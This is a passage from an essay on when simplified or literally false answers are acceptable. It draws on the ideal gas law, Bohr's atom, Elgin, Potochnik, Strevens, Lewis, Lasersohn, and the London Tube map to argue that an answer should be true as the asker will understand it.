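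Rice's further objection applies to both McMullin and Strevens, who assume that a model can be divided into accurate and distorted parts. He argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that many of the best scientific models can't be divided like this. Even van der Waals's equation gives a small example. For carbon dioxide at about 1,026 K, a/RT equals b, so the largest correction to the ideal gas law disappears. At that temperature and one litre per mole, the law is within 0.2% of van der Waals's equation. But ignoring only the forces between molecules, or only their size, gives an error of more than 4%. A speaker can leave out both or neither, and testing them one at a time would miss this.

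### Loosening what de-idealization requires

Other critics doubt that de-idealization describes what scientists do. In *Deidealization*, Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argue that scientists usually begin with a simple model and add to it, rather than simplifying a fully detailed picture of the real world, so there are no simplifying steps to reverse. Potochnik argues that scientists often leave idealizations in place without planning to remove them.

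Luo and Chua agree that nobody has a complete description of anything, since every physical theory breaks down somewhere. If justifying an idealization required returning to such a description, no idealization would be justified. They propose requiring only that the idealized model be shown to be close, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. By this standard, van der Waals's equation justifies using the ideal gas law at low pressure and high temperature, even though the equation treats molecules as hard spheres, which they aren't.

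They also allow cases with no constant like a or b to adjust. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and implied a singularity inside, a place where the theory breaks down. For a long time people suspected that the singularity was a product of the symmetry. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved a theorem that requires singularities under much more general conditions. He used different mathematics and a somewhat different definition of a singularity, rather than adding small irregularities to the old models. His theorem still supports the old models on that point, because it shows that a singularity doesn't depend on the symmetry.

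A third option is to compare a model with measurements. Luo and Chua give little weight to a single successful prediction, which is sensible, since Drude's theory made one by luck. They look for predictions that get closer to a range of measurements as scientists refine the model, and for gaps between prediction and measurement that stay the same across experiments. A stable gap shows how far one can trust the idealized model.

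Luo and Chua use "de-idealization" broadly, and they accept that some readers will want to keep the word for replacing one model with a better model of the same thing. Their more useful point is that a justification can be partial and hold only within certain limits.

### What a speaker may misdescribe

A speaker who knows the full answer is in the position that Knuuttila and Morgan say scientists are not in. The speaker does begin with the detailed account and simplify it, and can compare the two. (If the speaker's own account is mistaken, the comparison will be too.)

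When an asker wants to understand or predict a result to a certain precision, the speaker can apply Strevens's test to the full answer. If a factor drops out, the result follows whatever that factor is like, so a false statement about it doesn't affect the result. If the test leaves only a vaguer statement about the factor, such as "the forces are weak", the speaker can give the factor any definite value in the permitted range, and zero is usually the easiest to work with. For a gas near atmospheric pressure, the speaker can therefore say that the molecules don't attract each other, but not that they attract each other a hundred times more strongly than they really do, since attraction that strong would cut the pressure by more than half.

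A speaker may therefore misdescribe only what makes no difference to what was asked. When several factors can offset one another, as in carbon dioxide at 1,026 K, the speaker has to check whether they make a difference together as well as separately.

The rule depends on which result the person asking wants explained. For example, a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 saved computing time by treating nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could spread much further. Sullivan recounts that RIVM later removed this assumption because it blamed farms for too much of the pollution. The same shortcut might have been harmless in a study of the ground right beside a motorway.

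The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, which can be harmless for one question and misleading for another, even at the same pressure. Near atmospheric pressure, these forces change the pressure of carbon dioxide by less than 1%. But when the gas escapes through a narrow valve, it cools by about one degree for each bar of pressure it loses, because its molecules move apart against their mutual attraction. An ideal gas wouldn't cool. An explanation of why a fire extinguisher's nozzle gets so cold therefore has to include these forces.

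Weatherson draws a similar lesson from economics. Milton Friedman thought that if models with perfectly rational buyers and sellers succeed on some questions, that is evidence they will succeed on others, such as how much discrimination there is in a labour market. Weatherson replies that if irrationality was irrelevant to the earlier questions, success on them is no evidence of success on the next one. In the comments below the article, he allows that the inference is better when the questions are closely related.

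The rule also works only if the asker stays within the range where the misdescription makes no difference. Someone who learns the ideal gas law from examples near atmospheric pressure might apply it to a fire extinguisher that holds 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide in 3 litres. At 300 K the law gives about 380 bar. The real pressure is about 67 bar, because most of the carbon dioxide is liquid.

The speaker can state the range, as with the pendulum, or explain why the misdescription is harmless. Near atmospheric pressure, neighbouring molecules of carbon dioxide are about ten times their own width apart. At one litre per mole, they are only about three or four widths apart. Someone who hears "we can ignore the forces because the molecules are so far apart" may realize that squeezing the gas will make the forces matter. The explanation won't help with the cold nozzle, though, because a gas can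 cool in this way even when its molecules are far apart. A speaker who expects a question about the nozzle has to mention the forces.

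## Bohr's atom and understanding from a false picture

Many pupils learn that an atom is like a tiny solar system, with electrons circling a nucleus on fixed orbits. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed this model in 1913. Physicists replaced it in the 1920s, but it is still the most common picture of the atom, according to Scientific American's *Why It's Okay to Teach Wrong Ideas in Physics*.

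Bohr's atom is a harder case than the ideal gas law, because the orbits are most of what a pupil learns from it, and real atoms don't have them.

### What a pupil can work out from Bohr's atom

In Bohr's model of hydrogen, a single electron circles a single proton. The electrical attraction between them is just strong enough to hold the electron on its circle:

ke²/r² = mv²/r

Here m is the electron's mass, v its speed, r the radius of the orbit, e the size of the charge on each particle, and k a constant for the strength of electrical forces. This equation allows an orbit of any size. Bohr therefore added a rule that the electron's angular momentum, mvr, must be a whole number n times ħ, which is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Only certain orbits obey the rule, and their energies are

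E = −13.6 eV/n²

where an eV, or electronvolt, is a small unit of energy. The minus sign means that the electron would need that much extra energy to escape.

When the electron drops from the third orbit to the second, the atom gives out the difference as light:

13.6 × (1/2² − 1/3²) ≈ 1.89 eV

Light with this energy has a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which is red, and a hydrogen lamp does shine strongly at that wavelength.

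Quantum mechanics, which replaced Bohr's theory, gives the same energies apart from small corrections. But it doesn't have the electron follow a path, because the electron would then have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, which the theory rules out. In hydrogen's lowest state, the electron's orbital angular momentum is zero, whereas Bohr's rule makes it ħ.

The table compares some answers that a pupil could work out from Bohr's model with the modern ones.

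| | Bohr's model | Modern answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength of hydrogen's red line | 656 nm | 656 nm |
| Energy needed to free hydrogen's electron | 13.6 eV | 13.6 eV |
| Energy needed to free helium's last electron | 54.4 eV | 54.4 eV |
| Energy needed to free helium's first electron | 28.9 eV | 24.6 eV |
| Shape of hydrogen in its lowest state | Flat ring | Sphere |
| Orbital angular momentum in that state | ħ | 0 |

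(The figure of 28.9 eV assumes that helium's two electrons sit on opposite sides of one ring, as Bohr proposed.) The first three answers are right and the last three are wrong, but they all come from the same picture, and a pupil who knows only the picture can't tell which to trust.

Philosophers disagree about whether this pupil understands why hydrogen glows red. Veritists, also called factivists, hold that explanation and understanding require truth, or at least approximate truth. Their critics think a false assumption can be part of genuine understanding.

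### Felicitous falsehoods

Catherine Elgin (2022) sides with the critics in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*. She calls an inaccurate representation a "felicitous falsehood" if it helps people understand something because it is inaccurate.

It helps them by what Elgin calls exemplification. A paint card exemplifies a colour, meaning that it has the colour and serves as a sample of it. The card is also rectangular, but nobody takes it as a sample of a rectangle. Elgin thinks models work the same way. For example, diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a clearly stretched ellipse, although the real orbit is nearly a circle. She considers such a diagram correct if readers take it as a sample of an ellipse in general and not of the orbit's exact shape.

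Bohr's atom can be a felicitous falsehood in this sense. Both the imagined atom and real hydrogen have a series of separate energies, so the model can serve as a sample of that feature. The orbits, like the card's corners, would not be part of what is sampled. This works only for people who know which features the model samples, and the usual drawing of Bohr's atom makes the orbits far more noticeable than the energies.

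Elgin also holds that a good model *ought* to leave things out, even if its users could cope with more. One of her examples is water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the thread of water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. Someone who followed every detail of the flow would get an accurate description of one drop, but might never notice that gravity is irrelevant at that point or that very different liquids break in the same shape. Elgin (2018) therefore argues in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that even "an omniscient God would do well to deploy idealized models" to understand how fluids behave.

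If Elgin is right, a speaker who knows the full answer has a reason to simplify that doesn't depend on the asker's limits. But the example doesn't quite show that the speaker needs to say something false. Someone who could solve the full equations could solve them again with weaker gravity, or for a different liquid, and see that the shape stays the same. They would learn what Elgin wants them to learn by comparing true descriptions.

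### Explaining with orbits that don't exist

Bohr's orbits don't exist, but Bokulich (2016) argues in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth* that a fictional model can explain a real event if it correctly shows what the event depends on. She rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that an explanation is whatever in the world produced the event. On that view, Bohr's orbits couldn't explain anything.

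She doesn't think that just any fiction will do. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, gives three conditions for explaining something with a model:

1. The explanation makes essential use of the model.
2. The model correctly shows how the result would have differed if things had been different.
3. There is a justification for using the model, which specifies where and how far one can trust it.

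Bohr's hydrogen atom does well on these conditions. The model predicts that doubling the charge on the nucleus makes the electron four times as hard to remove, and measurements of helium with only one electron left confirm this. Physicists can also replace the electron with a muon, a particle about 207 times as heavy. Bohr's model correctly predicts that the muon will be about 186 times as hard to remove, once the calculation allows for the proton's movement. Quantum mechanics justifies these predictions by showing that Bohr's formula holds for atoms with one electron and fails for those with more.

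Bokulich's favourite examples come from later physics, where physicists explained results by electron orbits that nobody believed in. When they put hydrogen in a strong magnetic field, they found a series of unexpected peaks in its spectrum. Each peak matched a particular closed orbit that an electron would follow if it obeyed classical physics, and the physicists used these orbits to explain the peaks. Bohr similarly used the frequencies in an electron's classical orbit to explain which jumps between energy levels an atom can make, long after he had given up the idea that electrons follow paths.

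Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson object that such explanations borrow only the mathematics of classical orbits. A physicist could prove the same results from quantum mechanics without supposing that anything moves on an orbit. Bokulich replies that the mathematics gives insight only when physicists connect it with its physical meaning. Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, sees a tension in Bokulich's account. She wants the fictions to explain in their own right, but also says that they explain only if another theory justifies them. Bokulich answers that these are separate matters, since a picture can give more insight than the theory that justifies it.

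Another option is to argue that the model is less fictional than it looks. In *Fiction and Reality*, Zorzato (2023) defends a realist reading, on which models like Bokulich's partially represent a physical situation at a suitable level of abstraction. For Bohr's atom, this would presumably mean keeping the energy levels and ignoring the electron's paths.

### Why scientists keep false assumptions

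Potochnik requires approximate truth of a finished description but not of the assumptions behind it. In her terms, the assumption that electrons run on orbits is an idealization, and the formula for the energies is an idealized representation. (The orbits weren't an idealization to begin with. In 1913 they were a serious hypothesis, and only teachers who knew better could use them as a deliberate falsehood.)

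On her view, false assumptions can also convey information. When biologists use game theory to explain cooperation, a reader can infer from their false assumption about inheritance that the real system, whatever it is, doesn't disturb the pattern. This account, like Strevens's similar one, works for the ideal gas law. It doesn't fit Bohr's orbits, because they stand in for whatever fixes the energies rather than for an unimportant complication.

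Potochnik argues that veritism leaves three features of science unexplained. One is that scientists keep using idealized explanations even when they have more accurate ones. A veritist might tolerate some falsehood, but should presumably want as little as possible.

Scientists also have several explanations of the same thing and seldom try to merge them. Elgin points out, for example, that physicists model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as a rigid shell for others.

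Explanations also depend on who is asking. Mountain bluebirds are among the first birds to settle burnt land in North America, and more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. A biologist might want to know why western bluebirds are aggressive, why only some of them colonize new territory, or whether the two species interbreed. Each question calls for different idealizations.

The second and third features don't seem very troubling for veritists, because different questions have different true answers and people's interests determine which questions they ask. The first is harder to reconcile with veritism. Potochnik accepts that some version of veritism might accommodate all three, but she thinks it is more illuminating to start from the value of the falsehoods. She writes that "we lie a little bit" because people want a simple answer and there usually isn't one.

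### Are the orbits only convenient?

The usual veritist explanation of why scientists keep false assumptions is that they are convenient. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that this is all they are. A false assumption can make a calculation easier or an important feature more noticeable, but in their view neither of these adds to anyone's understanding of the world. They examine each example in three steps:

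1. They show that the falsehood makes something easier to calculate or to notice.
2. They show that a more accurate account leads to the same conclusions, perhaps with more work.
3. They show that the model succeeds only because of the parts that approximate the accurate account.

Bohr's atom passes the first two steps easily. The orbits are simple to draw and calculate with. Anyone who can solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, will get hydrogen's energy levels of −13.6 eV/n² without using the orbits.

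The third step is less straightforward. Bohr's rule gives the electron at level n an angular momentum of nħ. In quantum mechanics, the state at that level most like a circular orbit has an angular momentum of √(n(n − 1)) ħ. At n = 100, Bohr's value is only 0.5% too high, so the orbits are a good approximation for a highly excited atom. But for the third and second levels, which produce the red line, his values are 22% and 41% too high, and for the lowest level the true value is zero. His energies are right at every level, even where the angular momentum he derived them from is badly wrong.

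Sullivan and Khalifa say that if a model's false parts gave the right results without approximating the accurate equations, we could fairly suspect that the results were an artefact of the model. By that standard, a pupil gains something from Bohr's formula but little from his derivation of it.

A defender of Bohr's model could reply that the orbits are valuable for understanding because most pupils would never have learned about energy levels without them. Sullivan and Khalifa think this reasoning would count too many falsehoods as valuable. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by supposing that gas particles are a community of conscious beings who have banished Einstein. The supposition helps these people learn a truth, but it would be odd to count it as a contribution to physics.

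They also argue that the orbits seem so enlightening because people confuse understanding a model ("legibility") with understanding the world. Bohr's atom is very legible, but so are many crackpot theories.

The distinction is a good one, but Sullivan and Khalifa allow that scientists may get no understanding of the world from a model they can't read. Teachers normally face this problem with their pupils. A fourteen-year-old can't read Schrödinger's equation, so the teacher may still need the orbits, even if they deserve no credit for what the pupil understands.

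### Which parts explain the red line

Other veritists accept that falsehoods can help people understand but deny that they are part of the understanding. Insa Lawler takes this view of idealizations, according to Potochnik's summary. Pincock (2020), in *A Defense of Truth as a Necessary Condition on Scientific Explanation*, proposes that when scientists use a statement they believe to be false, they typically use it for some purpose other than representing the world. The explanatory statements can then all be true.

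This fits a physicist who uses Bohr's atom, keeps the energy levels and discards the orbits. It fits a pupil less well, because the pupil doesn't believe the orbits are false and so has no reason to discard them.

Khalifa's earlier position, which he calls quasi-factivism, is that understanding requires believing an approximately true explanation. Whether the pupil meets this requirement depends on which explanation the pupil gives. It is very nearly true that hydrogen has only certain energies and gives out red light when it drops from the third energy to the second, but it isn't even approximately true that hydrogen has only those energies because its electron can run only on certain orbits.

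Strevens's elimination test divides the cases the same way. If someone asks why the lamp shines at 656 nanometres, the answer follows from the two energy levels without the orbits. But if someone asks why the levels are where they are, Bohr's answer needs the orbits, because he needs mvr = nħ to get the energies. Strevens allows false statements only about things that make no difference, so he would have to deny that Bohr's model explains the levels.

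Bokulich's conditions support the opposite conclusion, because within its range the model correctly shows how the energy levels depend on the nucleus's charge and the particle's mass. So the two sides disagree about a real case, the pupil who has learned to derive −13.6 eV from an orbit. It seems best to say that this pupil knows what the energies depend on, which is a lot, but has a false idea of why only certain energies are possible.

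On some readings, the two sides are closer than this. Le Bihan (2021), in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, interprets Elgin as saying only that falsehoods give people access to truths that a model contains. An inaccurate model would then be valuable because it is partly accurate, which a veritist can accept. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, argues that models can be inaccurate throughout and still give people factive, or true, understanding.

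A veritist can also replace the falsehood with a truth about it. "Hydrogen's electron runs on fixed orbits" is false, but "hydrogen has the same energies *as if* its electron ran on fixed orbits" is true, hardly longer, and just as useful for calculating the red line. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen go further and argue that a model needn't involve any falsehood if people interpret it by the right rule. Veritists object to believing falsehoods but not to calculating with them, so someone who prefers the original wording can still use the orbits as a premise without believing in them.

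### Telling the pupil that the orbits are false

Both sides require some accuracy. Potochnik calls some accuracy requirement "undoubtedly necessary", and neither she nor a veritist would accept a model that put hydrogen's red spectral line in the green part of the spectrum. They disagree about whether every assumption behind the explanation has to be accurate too.

Both sides also have reason to worry about a pupil who believes in the orbits. A physicist who treats gas molecules as spheres doesn't claim that they are spheres, and Elgin says that using a model correctly requires knowing which features it can exemplify and which inferences it supports. Bokulich adopts a condition from the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who wrote in 1911 that people who use a scientific fiction must be expressly aware that it is one. The physicists who explained hydrogen's peaks met this condition, but a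 pupil whose teacher hasn't mentioned that the orbits are fictional does not.

The two views still imply different duties for a teacher. On a veritist view, a pupil who learns that the orbits are fictional gains a truth and loses a false belief, so warning the pupil improves their understanding by itself. This view also implies that once the pupil can follow a more accurate account, the only reason to keep the orbits is that they are easier to use.

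A critic of veritism can see the warning more as part of the instructions for using the model. The pupil has to know what not to infer from it, but the teacher needn't plan to replace it. Vaihinger thought that scientists should eventually eliminate their fictions, but Bokulich drops that condition. She gives light rays as an example of a fiction worth keeping. According to the wave theory they don't exist, but physicists still use them to explain shadows.

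Elgin also gives a reason for not adding too many corrections. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect a speaker to say no more than the conversation requires, so they assume that whatever the speaker includes is relevant. If a teacher explains a balloon with a long equation for real gases and adds that only the first term matters, the pupils will wonder why the other terms are there. By the same reasoning, a teacher who explains the red line and then lists every fault of Bohr's model may leave pupils thinking that the faults affect the line.

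One veritist answer is that Elgin's point is about conversation, not understanding, but that doesn't help a teacher, who has to decide what to say. A better answer is that speakers can correct such impressions. A teacher can say, "Electrons don't really move on orbits, but that makes no difference to the colour." This warns the pupil without suggesting that the warning matters for the question. So Elgin's argument is a stronger objection to long corrections than to a one-sentence warning.

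### Lies to children

In *The Science of Discworld* (1999), Terry Pratchett, Ian Stewart and Jack Cohen popularized the term *lie to children* for a false statement that prepares a child for a more accurate explanation later. The word "lie" is meant affectionately, since the teacher isn't trying to cheat anyone. But the definition includes a prediction that the false statement will make the accurate explanation easier to learn, and the false statement can't be excused this way if it makes the accurate explanation harder to learn.

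Some education researchers think that Bohr's atom stops students from learning how electrons really behave, and that teachers should therefore drop it. McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2008), in *Why we should teach the Bohr model*, reply that many people have accepted this claim although the evidence for it is weak. They tested it by designing lessons on models of the atom, including Bohr's and Schrödinger's, for university modern physics courses and then looking at how students described atoms in their final exams.

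The early results gave the critics some support. McKagan, Perkins and Wieman reported in *Should we teach the Bohr model?* that when the lessons didn't connect the models well enough, many students still had a Bohr-like view of atoms at the end of the course. They then revised the lessons so that students compared the models and practised building them. After that, most students used Schrödinger's model to describe atoms.

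This suggests that a false early picture can persist for years but that good teaching can dislodge it. All the lessons the study compared included Bohr's model, so it can't show whether learning the model first is helpful, or even harmless. The students were also taking a university physics course. Most people who learn about the orbits at school never take one, so the lie to children is the last thing they hear about atoms.

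For those people, the promise of a better explanation later does not excuse the school lesson, which has to be acceptable as it stands. A teacher can help a good deal in one lesson by saying what the picture is for and where it fails. The teacher might say, "Hydrogen gives out the colours it would if its electron could only move on certain orbits. There aren't really any orbits, and the method goes wrong for atoms with more than one electron."

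University of Waterloo's *Know the limit and teach within it!*, a series for chemistry teachers, warns them never to say that "we throw this model out and get a new one", on the grounds that each model of the atom refines the one before and none of the main concepts and calculations are lost. That is true of the energy levels and the calculation of the red line, but physicists did throw out the orbits. A pupil who hears only that later models "refine" Bohr's may imagine the same orbits with more detail.

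However, a warning alone may not achieve much. McKagan and colleagues found that students had much more trouble understanding why physicists developed each model than learning its features. A pupil may therefore repeat that the orbits aren't real without knowing what was wrong with them, and still picture a flat atom.

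## What is said by calling France hexagonal

Hardly anyone who hears that France is hexagonal expects its borders to be six straight lines, whereas many pupils believe that electrons follow Bohr's orbits. On a map, mainland France looks a little like a hexagon, with three sides on land and three on the sea, and the French often call it *l'Hexagone*. The philosopher J. L. Austin asked in *How To Do Things with Words* whether the statement is true. He thought it might be good enough for a top-ranking general, but not for a geographer. To anyone who insisted that it must be either true or false, he answered that it is a rough description, and is neither true nor false.

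Austin made a similar point about "Lord Raglan won the battle of Alma", a statement about the Crimean War. Some of Raglan's subordinates never received his orders, so the statement exaggerates, but Austin thought it perfectly justifiable in a school book. He concluded that "true" and "false" don't stand for anything simple, but mark whether something is the proper thing to say to a given audience for given purposes. He denied that this makes truth a matter of what works, because truth also depends on the facts and the speaker's knowledge of them.

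The view that the description is neither true nor false suits a speaker answering a particular person, but it runs into trouble when that person reasons from the rough statement. A hexagon with the area of mainland France would have only about 1,400 kilometres of coast along three of its sides. The real coast is far longer because of its bays and headlands. Someone who used the hexagon to plan coastal patrols would go wrong, and on this view it is hard to say what the mistake was. In most later accounts, rough statements are still true or false, and the task is to explain why they can be acceptable anyway.

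### Standards that rise and fall

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis compared a conversation to a game with a running score. The score includes what the speakers take for granted and how precise they are being. "France is hexagonal" is "true enough" by low standards of precision but not by high ones.

People can change the standards just by talking. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standards fall far enough to make that acceptable, and France can then be called hexagonal too. If someone points out the differences between Italy and a boot, the standards rise, and it is no longer acceptable to call France hexagonal.

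Lewis explained "true enough" with vague words such as "bald". There are many reasonable places to draw the line between bald and not bald, and a sentence is true enough if it is true for a large enough share of them, where the conversation determines how large. People treat a sentence that is true enough more or less as if it were simply true. Ball, in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, reads Lewis as making the stronger claim that the standards tend to shift to *make* what people say true. On either reading, the general and the geographer don't contradict each other.

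Lewis used this to answer Peter Unger, who had argued that hardly anything is flat. Unger reasoned that you may call the pavement flat, but you will have to admit that your desk is flatter, and nothing can be flatter than something flat, so the pavement isn't flat. Lewis replied that Unger had raised the standards partway through the argument, and that the pavement was still flat by the standards in force when you called it flat.

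He also noticed that standards are easier to raise than to lower, and that raising them seems commendable even when it is unhelpful. Experts are probably prone to this. A geographer who corrects the general may feel more truthful without having told the general anything useful.

*The Dynamics of Loose Talk* gives an example that fits this pattern. "Lena arrived at nine o'clock, but she did not arrive at nine o'clock exactly" sounds fine. "Lena did not arrive at nine o'clock exactly, but she arrived at nine o'clock" sounds odd, although the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. A speaker who gives both a rough answer and a correction should therefore give the rough answer first.

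### False but close enough

Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, was stricter than Lewis about what counts as true. If someone tells John that Mary arrived at three, and he later learns that she arrived fifteen seconds after three, it would be unreasonable of him to complain. But Lasersohn thought the statement was still false, though close enough to the truth for practical purposes.

His evidence is that "Although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" sounds contradictory. It wouldn't be contradictory if "the townspeople are asleep" meant only that nearly all of them were asleep. So the phrase seems to mean that all of them are asleep, and people tolerate small exceptions.

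Lasersohn's theory gives each expression a *pragmatic halo*, a set of things that differ from what the expression stands for only in ways that don't matter in the conversation. The halo of "three o'clock" might include times a few seconds either side of three. The halo of "hexagonal" would include shapes with slightly crooked sides, and in the general's conversation it would be wide enough to include the shape of France. Words such as "exactly" and "perfectly" shrink the halo, so "France is perfectly hexagonal" would be unacceptable even to the general.

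The number of exceptions matters less than what they are. If an army is waiting for a town to fall asleep before attacking, a scout can report that the townspeople are asleep even if a few insomniacs are awake at home. The report would be unacceptable if those few were lookouts.

In *Absolute gradable adjectives and loose talk*, Dinges (2023) points out a gap in this theory. A halo always includes what the words literally mean, so it can only make a statement weaker. But loose statements sometimes convey more than their literal meaning. For example, "Lena didn't arrive at three" is literally true if she arrived fifteen seconds later, but most people would take it to mean that she didn't arrive at about three. So a literally true answer can leave an asker with a false belief about what they asked.

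Dinges prefers a revised version of an account by Daniel Hoek, on which speakers pretend that something convenient is true. Someone who says "Hannah is 6 foot 2" pretends that Hannah is an exact number of inches tall. The question is how tall she is to the nearest inch, and the answer conveys that she is within half an inch of 6 foot 2. One could treat "France is hexagonal" the same way. The speaker pretends that countries are simple polygons, the question is which polygon France resembles most, and the answer is the hexagon.

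### Conclusions the hearer bothers to draw

Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, agree that statements like "France is hexagonal" are often strictly false, but they deny that speakers break any rule by making them. In their view, hearers expect relevance rather than literal truth, where relevance means roughly that a statement is worth the effort of understanding it. They argue that hearers don't object to strictly false approximations "as long as the conclusions they bother to derive from ...".

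In one of their examples, Mary suggests a cycling holiday in Holland to Peter because "Holland is flat". Peter correctly concludes that there won't be any mountain roads. The statement also implies that Holland has no hills at all, which is false, but Peter is unlikely to draw that conclusion. By the same test, the general can be told that France is hexagonal if he will conclude only that it is about as wide as it is long.

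They argue that standards of precision can't explain every case. If a lecturer says a lecture starts at five, students won't mind if it starts at ten past, but they will mind if it starts at ten to, because they will miss the beginning. The two errors are equally large, so a single standard of precision would have to allow both or neither. (A radio technician preparing to broadcast the lecture live wouldn't accept either.) And some words that are used loosely have no scale of precision. Someone with a cold who asks for a Kleenex will be happy with another brand of tissue, but the other brand isn't a Kleenex by any standard, however low.

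Some experimental evidence suggests that speakers adjust to what hearers need. Wilson and Sperber describe experiments by Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber in which a stranger asked people in public places for the time. People gave the exact minute or rounded to the nearest five, depending on how useful they thought the exact minute would be. Some people with digital watches rounded too, although reading out the display would have been easier.

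This is close to what a speaker giving a simplified answer needs, but the examples are short exchanges in which the speaker can easily guess what the hearer will do next. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* gives the example of someone who says she is going to a conference in Berlin when it is in Potsdam, just outside the city. That is harmless as small talk, but it would be less so if the listener remembered it a week later and booked her a hotel on the far side of Berlin.

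### True about one subject matter

Stephen Yablo's *Aboutness* offers a way to separate the true part of a false statement from the rest. He writes, as quoted in a talk abstract from the Collège de France, that a statement is partly true "insofar as it has wholly true parts". A part, in his sense, is something the statement implies whose subject matter is included in the statement's own.

*Logical Subtraction and Partial Truth* (2008), which summarizes some of Yablo's lectures, gives the example "the number of dragons is zero". Some philosophers deny that numbers exist, and if they are right, this statement is false. But the part about dragons, that there aren't any, is still true. We can subtract the claim that numbers exist and keep the rest.

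The condition about subject matter excludes irrelevant consequences, such as "France is hexagonal or Lima is in Peru", much as Schurz and Weingartner's rule did. If "hexagonal" means regularly hexagonal, a better candidate for a true part of the claim is that France is about as wide as it is long. The claim is then true about the country's proportions but false as a whole, because it is false about the course of the borders.

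In the abstract for a Collège de France talk, the philosopher Paul Égré questions whether this covers every case. Some partly true statements seem to have only one part, which is itself only half true. "France is hexagonal" may be one of them, since people who say it usually mean the whole outline, which is only roughly hexagonal. Yablo could perhaps reply that the subject matter is the country's *rough* shape, about which the statement is wholly true.

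However, being partly true doesn't make an answer correct. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is right about which side of the country the capital is on. That is enough for someone choosing which coast to fly to, but not for someone who wants the capital's name. For the answer to be correct, the true part has to be the part the asker wants, and the asker has to know not to rely on the rest.

### The Tube map and its key

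The London Underground map has straightened the lines and evened out the spaces between stations since 1933. It accurately shows which stations each line connects and in what order, but it is unreliable about distance. Much of it is false if read as a scale map.

Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, argue that a map or model doesn't represent anything as being a certain way until we add a *key*, a rule for turning its features into claims about the thing it represents. They give four conditions, which apply to the Tube map as follows:

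1. The map stands for the Underground network.
2. It displays certain features, such as a dark blue line joining the names of two stations.
3. It comes with a key that pairs these features with features of the network. For example, dark blue goes with the Piccadilly line.
4. At least one of the paired features is ascribed to the network, such as that Piccadilly line trains run between the two stations.

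A feature in the world can be very different from the one that represents it on the map. The Piccadilly line is blue on the Tube map, but its tracks are not blue. Frigg and Nguyen also describe a world map on which Chicago and London are 40 centimetres apart. The map's scale is 1 millimetre to 10 miles, so the distance it represents is 4,000 miles. Someone who concluded that the two cities are 40 centimetres apart would have misread the map.

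Their reply to Catherine Elgin, who treats many scientific models as felicitous falsehoods, uses the same idea. They think the following three claims are each attractive but can't all be true:

- Veritism is right: only what is true is acceptable.
- We have to take the claims of science literally.
- Much of science is literally false but still acceptable.

Elgin gives up the first claim, while Frigg and Nguyen give up the second. With the right key, for example, an infinite population in a model of evolution stands for one large enough for genetic drift to be negligible, and a real population can be that large. Strevens uses another such key when he reads a zero in a model as a sign that a factor makes no difference. Keys can be more complicated, as when engineers who drag a model ship through a tank need a non-linear formula to convert its resistance into that of the full-sized ship.

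Frigg and Nguyen admit that they have no conclusive argument for giving up the second claim rather than the first. Their reply does show that a literally false model can yield truths, which is enough for a speaker. But it also risks letting people excuse almost anything by inventing a key afterwards. A speaker who said that there are nine planets could claim to have been using a key that subtracts one. The key that matters must therefore be the one the asker actually uses.

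### A visitor without the key

Suppose a visitor at Covent Garden wants to get to Baker Street. On the Tube map, the dark blue line runs from Covent Garden through Holborn and Russell Square to King's Cross, where it meets the magenta line to Baker Street. Read with the right key, this correctly means that the visitor should take the Piccadilly line three stops and change to the Metropolitan line.

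The same visitor has already walked from Leicester Square to Covent Garden, which are next to each other on the map and only about 260 metres apart, in about three minutes. Later, at Chalfont & Latimer, far out to the north-west, the visitor sees that Chesham is also one stop away and allows ten minutes for a walk that takes well over an hour. The railway between these two stations is more than six kilometres long, about 24 times as long as the one between Leicester Square and Covent Garden, but the gap on the map is nowhere near 24 times as wide.

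The Tube map isn't false, because with its usual key it doesn't represent how far apart the stations are. The visitor misread it by applying the key for a street map. Frigg and Nguyen write that "an implicit key is still a key", and note that science students learn how to interpret models on the job. Londoners learn to read the Tube map in much the same way, but a visitor who arrived this morning hasn't had the chance to.

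A map's publisher can foresee this. Frigg and Nguyen compare models to the wing mirrors of cars, which are curved and make other vehicles look smaller and so further away. Manufacturers expect some drivers to read a wing mirror like a bathroom mirror, so they often engrave it with a warning that objects are closer than they appear. Frigg and Nguyen count this warning as a key. It is only a partial key, because it gives the direction of the correction but not the size. A note on the Tube map that distances aren't to scale would be weaker still, because it would stop the visitor from trusting the gap without giving any idea of how long the walk is.

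If a publisher knows that many visitors judge walks from the map and does nothing about it, it is fair to call the map misleading and hold the publisher partly responsible. The visitor is also responsible, for using the map for a purpose nobody offered it for.

It would be different if the visitor had asked a member of staff whether Chesham was too far to walk and been told, "It's the next stop." The reply is true, but as an answer to that question it means that Chesham isn't far, so the visitor hasn't misread it. The staff member is responsible for the wasted hour because the visitor relied on the answer for exactly what they had asked about.

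### Reading the answer as the asker will

These cases suggest that a simplified answer is correct if it is true as the asker will understand it. "France is hexagonal" is correct for the general, who takes it to describe the country's rough shape, but incorrect for a geographer who takes it to describe the borders. "It's the next stop" is correct for someone planning a train journey but incorrect for someone who has asked about walking.

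A speaker can follow the rule without settling whether rough statements are literally true. Lewis and Lasersohn can agree about what the general learned, even though Lewis would say he heard something true enough and Lasersohn would say he heard something false but close enough.

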